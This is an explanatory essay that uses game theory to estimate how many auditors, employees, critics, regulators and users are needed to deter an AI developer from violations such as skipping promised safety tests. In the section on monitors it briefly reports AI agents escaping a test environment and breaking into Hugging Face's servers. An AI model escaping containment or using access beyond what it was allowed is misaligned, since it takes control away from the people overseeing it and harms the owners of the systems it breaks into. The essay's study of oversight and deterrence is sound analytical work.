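# Can many independent monitors deter a powerful AI developer, and how many are needed?

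## Who the monitors are and why each waits for the others

Many people watch the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors test the models, users pay for them, employees see how the work is done, campaigners publicise complaints, and regulators and prosecutors enforce the law. Each of these is a *monitor*, someone who can observe a developer's conduct and penalise the developer for it. The penalty is a *sanction*. A *violation* is conduct that the monitors want to prevent, such as releasing a model without the safety tests that the company had promised. Developers are tempted to commit violations because doing so can save time, bring in revenue or give them a lead over rivals.

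Most sanctions are small next to such a gain. One auditor's refusal to certify a model will rarely outweigh a lead of several months, and one cancelled subscription never will. A developer that expects many sanctions at once has more to fear, but each monitor has reasons to wait for the others to act first. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) describes a similar coordination problem among citizens policing their government.

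### What monitors can do, and what the developer can do back

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. Nearly every kind of monitor had responded by the end of autumn.

An auditor can investigate, publish what it finds and refuse to certify. According to ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which released a detailed report in late August. But the developer largely decides what an auditor sees, and it can narrow that access or end the arrangement.

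Employees can disclose what no outsider could find, but the developer can fire them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and guessing where the line was. ABC News quoted OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out"; the company said the three had broken policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, a dismissal on grounds the company has not spelled out can make the remaining employees fear that they too will be punished for raising a concern. In June a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, as Claims Journal reported in *xAI Accused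 of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Critics can publish, campaign and sue. In November four nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against five AI developers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in. Developers can use the courts too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the recipients called this intimidation, while OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Musk. It also reports that a sheriff went to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, to serve a subpoena for his communications with state lawmakers. Encode had three full-time staff.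 One of the critics, whose account is reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, wrote that facing the world's highest-valued private company was "terrifying". A legal fight that a large developer would hardly notice can occupy a small group for a whole year.

Public authorities have stronger tools. A regulator can fine a company, and a prosecutor can compel answers. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Legislators can question a company in public and change the law. In October, twenty House Democrats jointly asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). A developer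 cannot fire a prosecutor, but it can fight her in court and lobby the people who set her budget.

At the other extreme, each user has little leverage. A user can cancel, but she would lose a useful service and barely hurt the developer.

### A game with three monitors

To see what these monitors have in common, suppose three of them watch one developer. The developer's amounts are in millions of dollars, and the monitors' amounts are in a separate, smaller unit.

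| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| G | what the violation is worth to the developer | 10 |
| d | probability that the violation comes to light | 0.8 |
| s | loss that one monitor's sanction causes the developer | 8 |
| m | quorum: how many monitors must act for the violation not to pay | 2 |
| n | pool: how many monitors could act | 3 |
| c | cost of acting, which a monitor pays whether or not the sanction succeeds | 1 |
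| R | retaliation cost, which the developer inflicts on a monitor who acted when the quorum was missed | 4 |
| v | benefit of taking part: what a monitor gains from having joined a sanction that succeeded | 3 |

If one monitor acts, the developer expects to lose 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, less than the 10 it gains from the violation. If two act, it expects to lose 12.8, so the quorum is two. The example assumes that either all three monitors detect a violation or none do, and that a full quorum deters the developer from retaliating. These assumptions simplify the arithmetic, but neither is safe in practice.

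Now suppose that a violation has come to light and each monitor must decide without seeing what the others do. Her payoff depends on how many of them act:

| Her choice | Neither of the others acts | One of the others acts | Both of the others act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor who acts alone loses 1 for acting and 4 from retaliation, for a payoff of −5. If at least one other monitor joins her, the sanction succeeds and she gains 3 but still loses 1 for acting, for a payoff of 2.

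An *equilibrium* is an outcome in which nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. "All act" is an equilibrium because a monitor who dropped out would get 0 instead of 2. "None acts" is also an equilibrium because a monitor who stepped forward would get −5 instead of 0. No other combination of definite choices is an equilibrium, since a lone actor would rather withdraw, and if two act, the third would rather join them.

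All three monitors prefer the outcome in which all act, but they can still get stuck in the one where none does. This is a *coordination failure*, in which nobody acts because nobody expects the others to, though all would gain if enough of them did. It can happen even if none of the monitors is timid or mistaken about the developer. A monitor who expects the others to hold back is right to hold back too, and by doing so she confirms what they expected of her. She also risks more by trusting the others than by doubting them, since she loses 5 if she wrongly expects them to act but forgoes only 2 if she wrongly expects them not to.

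Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, built a similar model with two buyers and a seller who may cheat them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade with him for one period. Only a boycott by both buyers deters cheating, but neither will start one unless she expects the other to join. The model therefore has both an orderly and a disorderly equilibrium, with the same people and powers in each.

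A sufficient threat therefore does not guarantee a good outcome. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches the same result for two countries that agree to restrain their AI development. Monitoring must be intensive enough that neither country gains by secretly breaking the agreement, but not so burdensome that either would prefer a race. Even when both conditions hold, a race between the two countries remains an equilibrium.

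### Two reasons to wait

People may hold back because they fear acting alone or because they hope others will do the work, and they often confuse these two reasons. The Living Fossils' *Do Eclipses Cause Rebellions?* distinguishes them for would-be rebels, who need to act together, though each would also like to enjoy a successful rebellion without the danger of taking part.

The second motive is *free riding*, which means leaving the burden of a sanction to others while still benefiting from it. The table above excludes it by assuming that only the monitors who take part gain anything, which is often unrealistic. If a sanction forces a developer to restore its safety tests, everyone is safer, including the monitors who did nothing. Suppose instead that all three monitors receive the benefit of 3 whenever the sanction succeeds. The row for holding back changes from 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 3. A monitor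 who expects both others to act now gets 3 by staying out and 2 by joining, so she stays out, and "all act" is no longer an equilibrium. "None acts" still is, and so is any outcome in which exactly two act, though the monitors would have to settle which of them stays out.

Economists call actions *strategic complements* when each monitor is more willing to act the more others act, and *strategic substitutes* when each is less willing. Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* illustrates complements by quoting Michael Chwe, whose books include *Rational Ritual* (2001), as saying that he is more likely to support an authority, or an insurgency against it, the more others support it. The revised example contains both patterns. A monitor's advantage from acting rises from −5 when no others act to 2 when one other does, because the monitor needs others to reach the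 quorum. The advantage falls to −1 when two others act, because they reach the quorum on their own.

The distinction between fear and free riding matters because a remedy for one can make the other worse. A monitor who is assured that two others have already committed has nothing left to fear, but if the benefit is shared, she also has no reason to join. Free riding needs a different remedy, such as a reward that only participants receive or a quorum that every monitor knows cannot be met without her. Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers are in that position, since the boycott fails if either one stays out. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) makes a related distinction for AI policy in general, between coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, and competitive situations such as races, where they diverge. Collective action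 is generally easier where interests align, which suggests that a group held back only by fear is more likely to act than one held back by free riding.

### Common knowledge

For a group of monitors to move from "none acts" to "all act", the violation must become *common knowledge*, meaning that every monitor knows about it, every monitor knows that all the others know, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that only she knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

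Three monitors who each receive the same leaked document in private are like the students before the remark. Each knows of the violation but doesn't know whether the others do, so she can't count on them to join her. If a newspaper prints the document, each monitor knows that the others know, but she still can't be sure they will act. Her willingness to act depends on what she expects of the others, which depends on what they expect of her.

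The monitors must also agree on whether what they saw was a breach. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, each of the two buyers has a private standard for what counts as cheating, so they can watch the same sale and disagree about whether the seller cheated. To boycott together, they need a public body that rules on whether conduct is a breach, and each must know that the other follows its rulings. Similarly, one employee may read the October firings as retaliation and another as enforcement of a confidentiality policy, and neither can be sure how a third colleague reads them.

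Some experimental evidence suggests that hearing a message publicly matters, apart from its content. On a page from CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, Chwe describes an experiment by a researcher named Arias with a radio soap opera about violence against women. People who heard it alone at home showed no significant change in attitude, but the programme had an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Chwe attributes this to public listeners knowing that others had heard it. People who listen together can also talk it over, which might account for part of the difference.

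Some people in AI companies already think in these terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It notes that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. It probably did, but Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so a junior researcher at either company ran little risk by adding her name. Her signature is therefore weak evidence that she would defy her employer. In Jackson's (2016) model of revolts, protests reveal how many people are willing to take part because protesting is difficult or risky, and easier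 forms of communication may not reveal this.

### Deterrence leaves few traces

*Deterrence* means that the prospect of a sanction prevents the violation, while punishment is the sanction carried out afterwards. If the developer in the example expects all three monitors to act, violating is worth 10 − 0.8 × 24 = −9.2 to it, so it complies. No monitor then has to act, so the burden of acting and the benefit of taking part, both shown in the table, remain hypothetical.

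This makes the evidence hard to interpret. When a developer behaves well and three monitors stay idle, deterrence may be working, but the developer may also never have been tempted, or may have committed a violation that nobody discovered. The lawsuit and subpoena that followed the Hugging Face break-in show that monitors can act, but the prospect of their acting had not prevented the break-in. The number of sanctions is therefore a poor measure of deterrence, since it could rise because monitors have become more willing to act or because the developer has become more willing to commit violations. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter sets the temptation and can compare groups that face a threat with groups that do not.

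A boycott starts only after the cheating has happened, and it costs the buyers money. Hadfield and Weingast argue that it is worth that cost only because it will discourage later breaches, so both buyers need the seller to believe that they will coordinate again.

To judge whether a real group of monitors deters a developer, we first calculate the quorum, m, from G, d and s. We then consider how a single monitor weighs c, R and v against her estimate of the chance that enough others will act. These two results let us ask whether a larger pool, n, makes the quorum easier to reach or only gives each monitor more people to wait for. Next, we consider how the developer can respond by harming some monitors while sparing or paying others. Since reports of violations can be wrong, someone must decide how many should trigger a sanction. Monitors also need reasons to expect one another to act, such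 as pledges that bind only if enough others sign. We then apply the method to the monitors of 2026, starting with users, auditors, employees and critics before turning to regulators and legislators. Finally, we ask how well the evidence on deterrence and group size supports the answers.

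## Working out how many monitors must act

A developer weighing a violation compares what it would gain with what the monitors would cost it. Suppose it keeps the gain, G, whether or not anyone finds out. With probability d the violation comes to light, and each of the m monitors who then act costs the developer s. The expected loss is d × s × m, so the violation does not pay if

d × s × m ≥ G.

To find the quorum, divide G by d × s and round up.

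Suppose a developer can gain $100 million by releasing a model early, without the safety tests it promised. The omission has a 50% chance of being discovered, and if it is, each monitor who acts costs the developer $20 million. Each monitor therefore adds 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million to the expected loss, so the quorum is ten. With exactly ten, the developer breaks even on average, so a cautious group would want an eleventh.

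| Case | G ($ million) | d | s ($ million) | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| The gain doubles | 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Detection halves | 100 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| Detection is certain | 100 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Each sanction costs twice as much | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 5 |
| Each sanction costs a quarter as much | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 40 |

The quorum is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the chance of detection and the size of each sanction. Better detection cannot lower the quorum below five, because even if every violation were detected, it would take five sanctions of $20 million to match the gain.

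Outsiders know these numbers only roughly. Only the developer knows what an early release is worth to it, and undiscovered violations leave no record from which to estimate d. If G could be anything from $50 million to $200 million, and d anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the quorum could be as low as 4 or as high as 34. The developer also acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it believes the chance of discovery is 0.2 when it is really 0.5, ten willing monitors will punish the violation if it is discovered, but it would have taken 25 to deter it.

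### Unequal monitors

Monitors differ greatly in how large a sanction they can impose on a developer, so counting them can mislead. The general condition is that the sanctions of those who act must total at least G / d, which is $200 million in the example. One monitor who can cost the developer $200 million is enough alone, while a hundred users who each cost it $10,000 contribute only $1 million.

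Suppose a pool has one monitor who can impose a sanction of $120 million and ten who can impose $20 million each. The large monitor and four of the others reach the required $200 million, so five monitors can be enough. Without the large monitor, all ten of the others must act. Dividing the total by the average sanction, about $29 million, gives a quorum of seven, which is wrong in both cases. A better method is to identify which groups reach the total and whether any of them can do so without the largest monitor.

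The calculation also assumes that every sanction costs the developer the same amount, but later ones often cost less. Once two auditors have refused to certify a model, most customers who care about certification have already left, so a third refusal costs little. If each sanction costs the developer 5% less than the previous one, the quorum rises from 10 to 14. If each costs 10% less, the total approaches $200 million but never reaches it, so no number of monitors is enough. Sanctions of different kinds, such as a lost certificate, a lawsuit and a resignation, are less likely to overlap in this way.

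### Sanctions that take effect only if enough monitors act

Some sanctions happen in full or not at all. Suppose a developer loses a licence worth $300 million only if at least ten monitors testify against it. If ten are certain to testify, the expected loss is 0.5 × 300 = $150 million and the violation is unprofitable. If only nine testify, the developer loses nothing. A group can also create such a threshold by adopting a voting rule for a joint response.

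The developer therefore cares about how likely it is that ten will come forward. The violation stops paying once that chance reaches two-thirds, since 0.5 × 2/3 × 300 = 100. Let each monitor act with probability 0.4. What follows depends on whether the monitors decide independently or all move together:

| Pool | Chance that ten act, if each decides independently | Expected loss ($ million) | Chance that ten act, if all move together | Expected loss ($ million) |
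|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | almost 0 | 40% | 60 |
| 25 | 57.5% | 86 | 40% | 60 |
| 27 | 69% | 104 | 40% | 60 |
| 35 | 94% | 141 | 40% | 60 |

With independent monitors, the smallest pool that deters the developer is 27. A pool of 35 deters it comfortably, but a pool of 25 fails. Even though ten of the 25 will act on average, often fewer than ten do, and then the developer keeps its licence.

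If the monitors all act or all hold back, enlarging the pool doesn't change the 40% chance that they act or the expected loss of $60 million, so the violation is as profitable against a thousand monitors as against ten. Acting together helps deterrence only when the pool is small. Ten monitors who act together all testify 40% of the time, while ten independent monitors would almost never all testify.

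Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all violations get heavy press coverage and each monitor acts on these with probability 0.7, while the other half get little coverage and she acts on those with probability 0.1. She still acts with probability 0.4 on average. But in a pool of 35, ten or more monitors now act on only about half of violations, nearly always those with heavy coverage, which is too few to deter the developer. Deterrence would take between 80 and 90 of these monitors, compared with 27 independent ones. Monitors who rely on the same newspaper, funder or lawyer's advice are likely to be linked like this. The game with three monitors is an extreme case, since its two equilibria are that all act and that none does.

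None of this applies to sanctions that add up. If each monitor who acts costs the developer $20 million regardless of what the others do, 25 monitors with an average willingness of 0.4 produce an expected loss of $200 million, whether they decide separately or together. A developer that cares only about its average outcome is therefore indifferent to how closely their decisions are linked. Before anyone recruits more monitors, it is worth finding out whether the sanction has a threshold and, if so, whether the new monitors would decide independently.

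### Sanctions that arrive too late

So far the developer has kept the whole gain even if the monitors discover the violation. Fewer monitors may be needed if an early sanction stops the violation before the gain is complete. Suppose the $100 million comes in evenly over ten months, and monitors who discover the violation can halt it as well as penalise it. If discovery comes after three months, the developer keeps $30 million when caught and $100 million when not, for an average of $65 million. Seven monitors are then enough. If discovery comes after ten months, the developer already has the full $100 million, and ten monitors are needed again.

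Delay also weakens the sanction itself. A young company that discounts the future at 20% a year treats a loss of $20 million two years from now as a loss of about $14 million today, which raises the quorum from 10 to 15. In the meantime, the developer may also use the gain to hire better lawyers or to win customers who can't easily leave.

*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how quickly monitors must find a violation when two rival states have agreed to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other has a limited window to find out and restart its own programme before it falls behind. In the paper's example, which uses illustrative payoffs, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. A state gets 2.5 if it keeps the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't discover this in time, and 1.0 if it cheats and its rival does. Cheating therefore gains it 0.7 if undiscovered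 and loses it 1.5 if discovered, so it has no expected gain from cheating once the chance of discovery within the window reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

In the model, findings arrive at random at a constant average rate. A 32% chance of at least one finding in 12 months requires 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. That rate is modest, and it leaves a breakout (a secret resumption of development) with a 68% chance of success. At this threshold, a state that calculates correctly has no reason to cheat, but one that miscalculates or likes taking risks would probably succeed if it cheated. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. Whoever sets the level of monitoring has to decide whether it is enough to make violations not worth attempting or whether most violations must fail.

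The required rate also rises with time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a cheat needs less and less time to catch up. After a year, the window in the example has shrunk to 8.6 months and the states need 0.0445 findings a month. After two years, the window is 5.7 months and they need 0.0667. By then, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either state. The agreement can hold until month 18.9 at the latest, or month 10.9 if there is a two-month delay between a finding and the response.

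The numbers don't carry over to a company and its monitors, who respond to a violation by imposing costs rather than joining a race, but detection depends on time in both cases. In the $100 million example, a 50% chance of discovery within 12 months corresponds to about one finding every 17 months. If the developer can secure its gain in six months, the same monitoring has only a 29% chance of discovering the violation in time. If sanctions after that point wouldn't hurt the developer, the quorum rises from 10 to 18, even though each monitor is as strong and as willing to act as before.

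Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that by the time regulators understand an AI system and complete the formal steps needed to respond, the technology may have moved past the problem their rule addresses. A monitor who can apply a small sanction within a week may therefore add more to deterrence than one whose large sanction takes three years.

### Becker's rule and its limits

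The comparison of a gain with an expected penalty comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of her time and resources, so he needed no special theory of the criminal mind. With probability p she is convicted and keeps her income from the offence minus the punishment; otherwise she keeps all of it. For a developer, p becomes d and the punishment becomes s × m. Because the offence is compared with the alternatives, G should be the *extra* gain from the violation over the most profitable lawful course. For example, a developer that could finish its safety tests in a month gains only a month's lead by skipping them.

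Multiplying the probability by the penalty assumes that the developer is neutral about risk. On that assumption, ten monitors with a d of 0.5 deter as well as fifty with a d of 0.1, since both produce an expected loss of $100 million. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher probability of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and that the reverse holds for those who dislike it. The studies he cites, of seven serious crimes in American states, usually found that probability had the larger effect. Those offenders were burglars and robbers, not companies, so the finding is only weak evidence about AI developers. But if the people who run AI developers also like risk, raising d by a given percentage will deter them more than raising the number of monitors by the same percentage.

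The rule requires many more monitors when the developer's potential gain is very large. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is about $109 million a day, more than the gain in the example. Investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A violation that raised that valuation by 1% would be worth $12.5 billion. If each monitor added $10 million of expected loss, the quorum would be 1,250.

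Competition increases the gain further. Friedman lists what the first company to market with a highly capable model might win, including market share, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. A company that diverts computing power to safety on its own risks losing all this to a rival that doesn't. But monitors can also take more away from a company this large. Losing the right to sell in a large market would cost it far more than $300 million. The quorum becomes unmanageable when the gain grows with the company but the sanctions don't.

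A second limit is that a developer cannot lose more than it has. If monitors and courts can take at most $150 million from it, including whatever it gained, the expected loss in the example cannot exceed $75 million, and no number of monitors will deter it. The law can also set a lower limit. California's SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The limit on what a company has to lose matters most for small companies and those making a large bet. With an even chance of discovery, a violation that would more than double a company's value is profitable on average, even if the company would lose everything when caught.

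Friedman calls this the judgment-proof problem and illustrates it with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that after a large enough disaster, there might be no working court to sue in.

However, a company can be deterred even if it couldn't pay for the harm, as long as it has enough to lose to outweigh its gain, which may be much less than the cost of the harm. The harder problem is that liability usually applies only after the harm occurs. If skipping the tests has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and only a disaster brings a sanction, then d is at most 0.01, and offsetting a gain of $100 million takes a threatened loss of at least $10 billion. Monitors who penalise skipping the tests can deter with far smaller penalties, because they don't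 have to wait for a disaster.

Friedman would remedy this by making the other leading AI companies pay whatever the violator cannot. This would not increase the most the violator can lose, but it would give its rivals a reason to watch it, and they understand its work better than most outsiders do. He recognises that companies might take more risks if others share the cost, and suggests that the rivals pay only after the violator has exhausted its own means.

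Some gains can't be offset with money. Becker counted income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so the condition can formally cover a developer that wants glory or influence by assigning it a larger G. But if its leaders believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will settle humanity's future, no fine may be large enough to make them accept coming second. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Someone who reasons like this sees little value in restraint, because he expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

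A fine makes a violation more expensive, but it may never be large enough to deter such a developer. Other sanctions prevent the developer from gaining by the violation, as when a court halts a release or a cloud provider withdraws the computing power that a training run needs. One monitor who can stop such a developer's work in time is therefore more useful than any number who can only impose fines.

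## Working out when a single monitor will act

A developer has little to fear unless individual monitors are willing to act, however low the quorum. In the basic model, a monitor who acts gets v − c if at least m − 1 others also act, and −c − R if fewer do. A monitor who doesn't act gets 0.

Let p be her own estimate of the chance that at least m − 1 others will act. On average, acting is then worth

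p × v − (1 − p) × R − c

to her, which is zero or more if

p ≥ (c + R) / (v + R).

The fraction on the right is the confidence she needs in order to act. Its numerator is what she loses by acting in vain, and its denominator is how much better off she is if she acts and succeeds than if she acts and fails. In the game with three monitors, the fraction is (1 + 4) / (3 + 4), so each monitor acts only if she thinks there is at least a 71% chance that one of the other two will.

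The confidence a monitor needs before she will act depends heavily on retaliation. Suppose she loses 1 by acting and gains 10 from a successful sanction. The last column shows the effect of doubling that gain.

| Retaliation cost (R) | Confidence needed if v = 10 | Confidence needed if v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 9 | 53% | 34% |
| 90 | 91% | 83% |

A user who cancels a subscription may be in the first row, since she risks only minor inconvenience. An employee who could lose her career may be in the last row. Doubling the benefit halves the confidence the user needs to act but hardly changes the employee's decision. Lowering the confidence the employee needs to 53% through rewards alone would require raising v from 10 to about 83. Protecting her from retaliation is likely to be cheaper.

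The rule does not cover how she estimates p. Suppose the quorum is 10 and the pool is 19, so at least nine of the other 18 must act with her. If she is sure that each of them will act with probability 0.5, independently of the rest, then p is 59%, which is enough for a monitor in the middle row to act. If she thinks the probability is 0.4, p falls to 26% and she does not act. She rarely knows the others well enough to tell 0.4 from 0.5, and their willingness to act also depends on what they expect her to do.

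### How slight private doubt leaves one equilibrium

The game with three monitors had two equilibria, and nothing in it showed which one to expect. It assumed that every monitor knew all the payoffs exactly and knew that the others did too. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that the result changes if each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They called such games *global games*. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the idea to explain attacks on currencies, in which speculators profit only if enough of them sell at once. Their survey *Global Games* (2000) explains the reasoning with two investors, and the same reasoning applies to two monitors.

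Let θ be the strength of the case against the developer. A monitor who acts gets θ if the other monitor also acts and θ − 1 if the other does not. A monitor who holds back gets 0. If θ is above 1, acting is better whatever the other does, and if θ is below 0, holding back is better. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both act and one where neither does.

Now suppose that neither monitor sees θ directly. Each forms her own reading of it, with a small random error, and knows that the other does the same. Before her reading, neither has any idea how strong the case is.

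A monitor whose reading is below 0 will hold back. If her reading is exactly 0, the other monitor's reading is as likely to be below 0 as above it, so there is at least a 50% chance that the other holds back. Acting would then give her −0.5 at best, so she holds back too, as does a monitor whose reading is slightly above 0. Once both monitors can work this out, each knows that the other will also hold back at those readings, which makes acting unattractive at somewhat higher readings. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, repeating this reasoning raises the reading below which neither acts from 0 to 0.15, then to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.36, and ever closer to 0.5.

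The same reasoning applies to high readings. A monitor with a reading of 1 sees at least a 50% chance that the other will act, so her expected payoff from acting is at least 0.5. She therefore acts, and so does a monitor with a slightly lower reading. Repeating this step lowers the reading above which everybody acts towards 0.5. The two limits meet there, leaving only one equilibrium, in which each monitor acts if her reading is above 0.5 and holds back if it is below. With smaller errors in the readings, the argument takes more steps, but the limits still meet at 0.5.

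With more than two monitors, a monitor on the margin, whose reading is exactly at the cutoff, must judge how many of the others will act. They will act if their readings are higher than hers. She cannot infer from her reading how it ranks among the n readings, so it is equally likely to hold any rank. The number of others who act is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1. In a pool of ten, each number from zero to nine has a 10% chance. Morris and Shin prove this for any number of players and any error distribution, provided that the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution.

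A monitor would reach the same belief if she had no idea how willing monitors in general are to act, and thought every probability of acting from 0 to 1 equally likely. This leaves her much less certain how many will act than if she believed that each colleague tosses a fair coin. Coin tosses would almost certainly lead about half of a large group to act, while under the equal-chances belief, nobody acting is as likely as exactly half the group acting.

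In equilibrium, only the marginal monitor holds exactly this belief. A monitor who has seen much stronger evidence expects most of the others to have seen it too. But Morris and Shin show that a player who always held this belief would make the same choices as one who followed the whole chain of reasoning. A monitor can therefore use it as a rule of thumb without working through the game theory.

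### From confidence to the size of the pool

Under the equal-chances belief, the sanction fails if the number of others who act is anything from 0 to m − 2. That is m − 1 of the n possible numbers, so the chance of success is 1 − (m − 1)/n. Putting this into the confidence rule and solving for n gives the smallest pool in which a monitor will act:

n ≥ (m − 1)(v + R) / (v − c).

The next table applies this to the quorum of ten from the $100 million example, with c = 1 throughout. The other columns show the effect of a higher quorum or a smaller benefit.

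| Retaliation cost (R) | m = 10, v = 10 | m = 20, v = 10 | m = 10, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 19 | 41 | 39 |
| 90 | 100 | 212 | 282 |

At R = 90, a sanction that needs ten willing monitors requires a pool of 100, because each monitor accepts at most a 9% chance of failure. The sanction fails if anywhere from zero to eight others act. These nine outcomes are equally likely, so their chances add up to 9% only if there are 100 possible outcomes, which takes a pool of 100 monitors. In the first column, every extra unit of retaliation cost adds one monitor to the required pool. A developer that can make retaliation harsher at little expense therefore has an advantage over a movement that must recruit its members one at a time.

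The formula gives 1 × 7 / 2 = 3.5, so the game needs four monitors, one more than it has. With three, a monitor on the margin sees a two-thirds chance that at least one of the others will act, but she needs a 71% chance to act herself. She holds back, and the developer can commit the violation even though "all act" is an equilibrium that every monitor would prefer. Adding a fourth monitor would change this, as would reducing the retaliation loss from 4 to 3 or raising the benefit of taking part from 3 to 3.5.

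In this account, the developer need not retaliate against anyone, because if all three monitors hold back, there is nobody to punish. Morris and Shin find something similar in currency markets when the errors in speculators' private information are very small. Larger reserves reduce attacks on a central bank only by changing what speculators expect of one another. The bank never needs to spend them to defeat an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. A low number of retaliation cases is therefore weak evidence that monitors feel safe, since they may be too frightened to act.

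### What the formula assumes

The formula gives a benchmark for comparing groups and remedies. It does not forecast how many monitors will deter a real developer, because it depends on several assumptions that often do not hold for real groups.

It treats the monitors as identical, deciding at the same moment and caring only about their average payoff. It also assumes that each is more willing to act when more of the others do, which can fail if the benefits reach people who did not take part. And it assumes that every monitor who acts in vain suffers the same retaliation, but a developer may prefer to punish only a few.

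A less obvious assumption is that some violations are so serious that a monitor would act alone. The earlier reasoning worked inward from both ends of the range of readings, and without the upper end we can't rule out an equilibrium in which nobody ever acts. In the basic model, a lone monitor always loses by acting, so the argument needs a further assumption, such as that some cases are so grave that she would act from conscience and accept the consequences. If no such case is conceivable, the monitors may stay idle however many there are.

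Private knowledge must also be precise compared with public knowledge. Suppose the monitors in the two-person example also read a public report on the strength of the case. With private errors of 0.1, Morris and Shin's condition implies that a report with a typical error of 0.2 still leaves a single equilibrium. A report with an error of 0.1 can bring back several equilibria, because both monitors give it so much weight that each can predict the other's thinking. The slides for Morris and Shin (2007), *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the recent criticisms of the theory and note that market prices can act as a public signal. They also raise the problem that nobody may know what the private signals are in real life.

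A published audit or a front-page story can give monitors shared information, as prices do for traders in a market. The benchmark therefore fits best when monitors learn of a violation separately, through leaks, rumours or their own tests. After heavy publicity, "all act" and "none acts" may both be possible again, and which one happens will depend on what the monitors have come to expect of each other.

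### When everyone has to act

The benchmark looks most doubtful in the first row of the table, where a quorum of ten needs a pool of only ten, so the sanction fails if even one monitor stays out. A monitor who risks no retaliation needs only 10% confidence to act, and the equal-chances belief gives her exactly that.

Economists have studied games of this kind since *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested what became known as the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest number that anyone chose. Each player earns $1.30 a round if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) recounts that groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the worst outcome,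 with everyone choosing 1. In one treatment the experimenters removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than the others, and the groups soon reached the best outcome. When they restored the penalty, the groups collapsed again.

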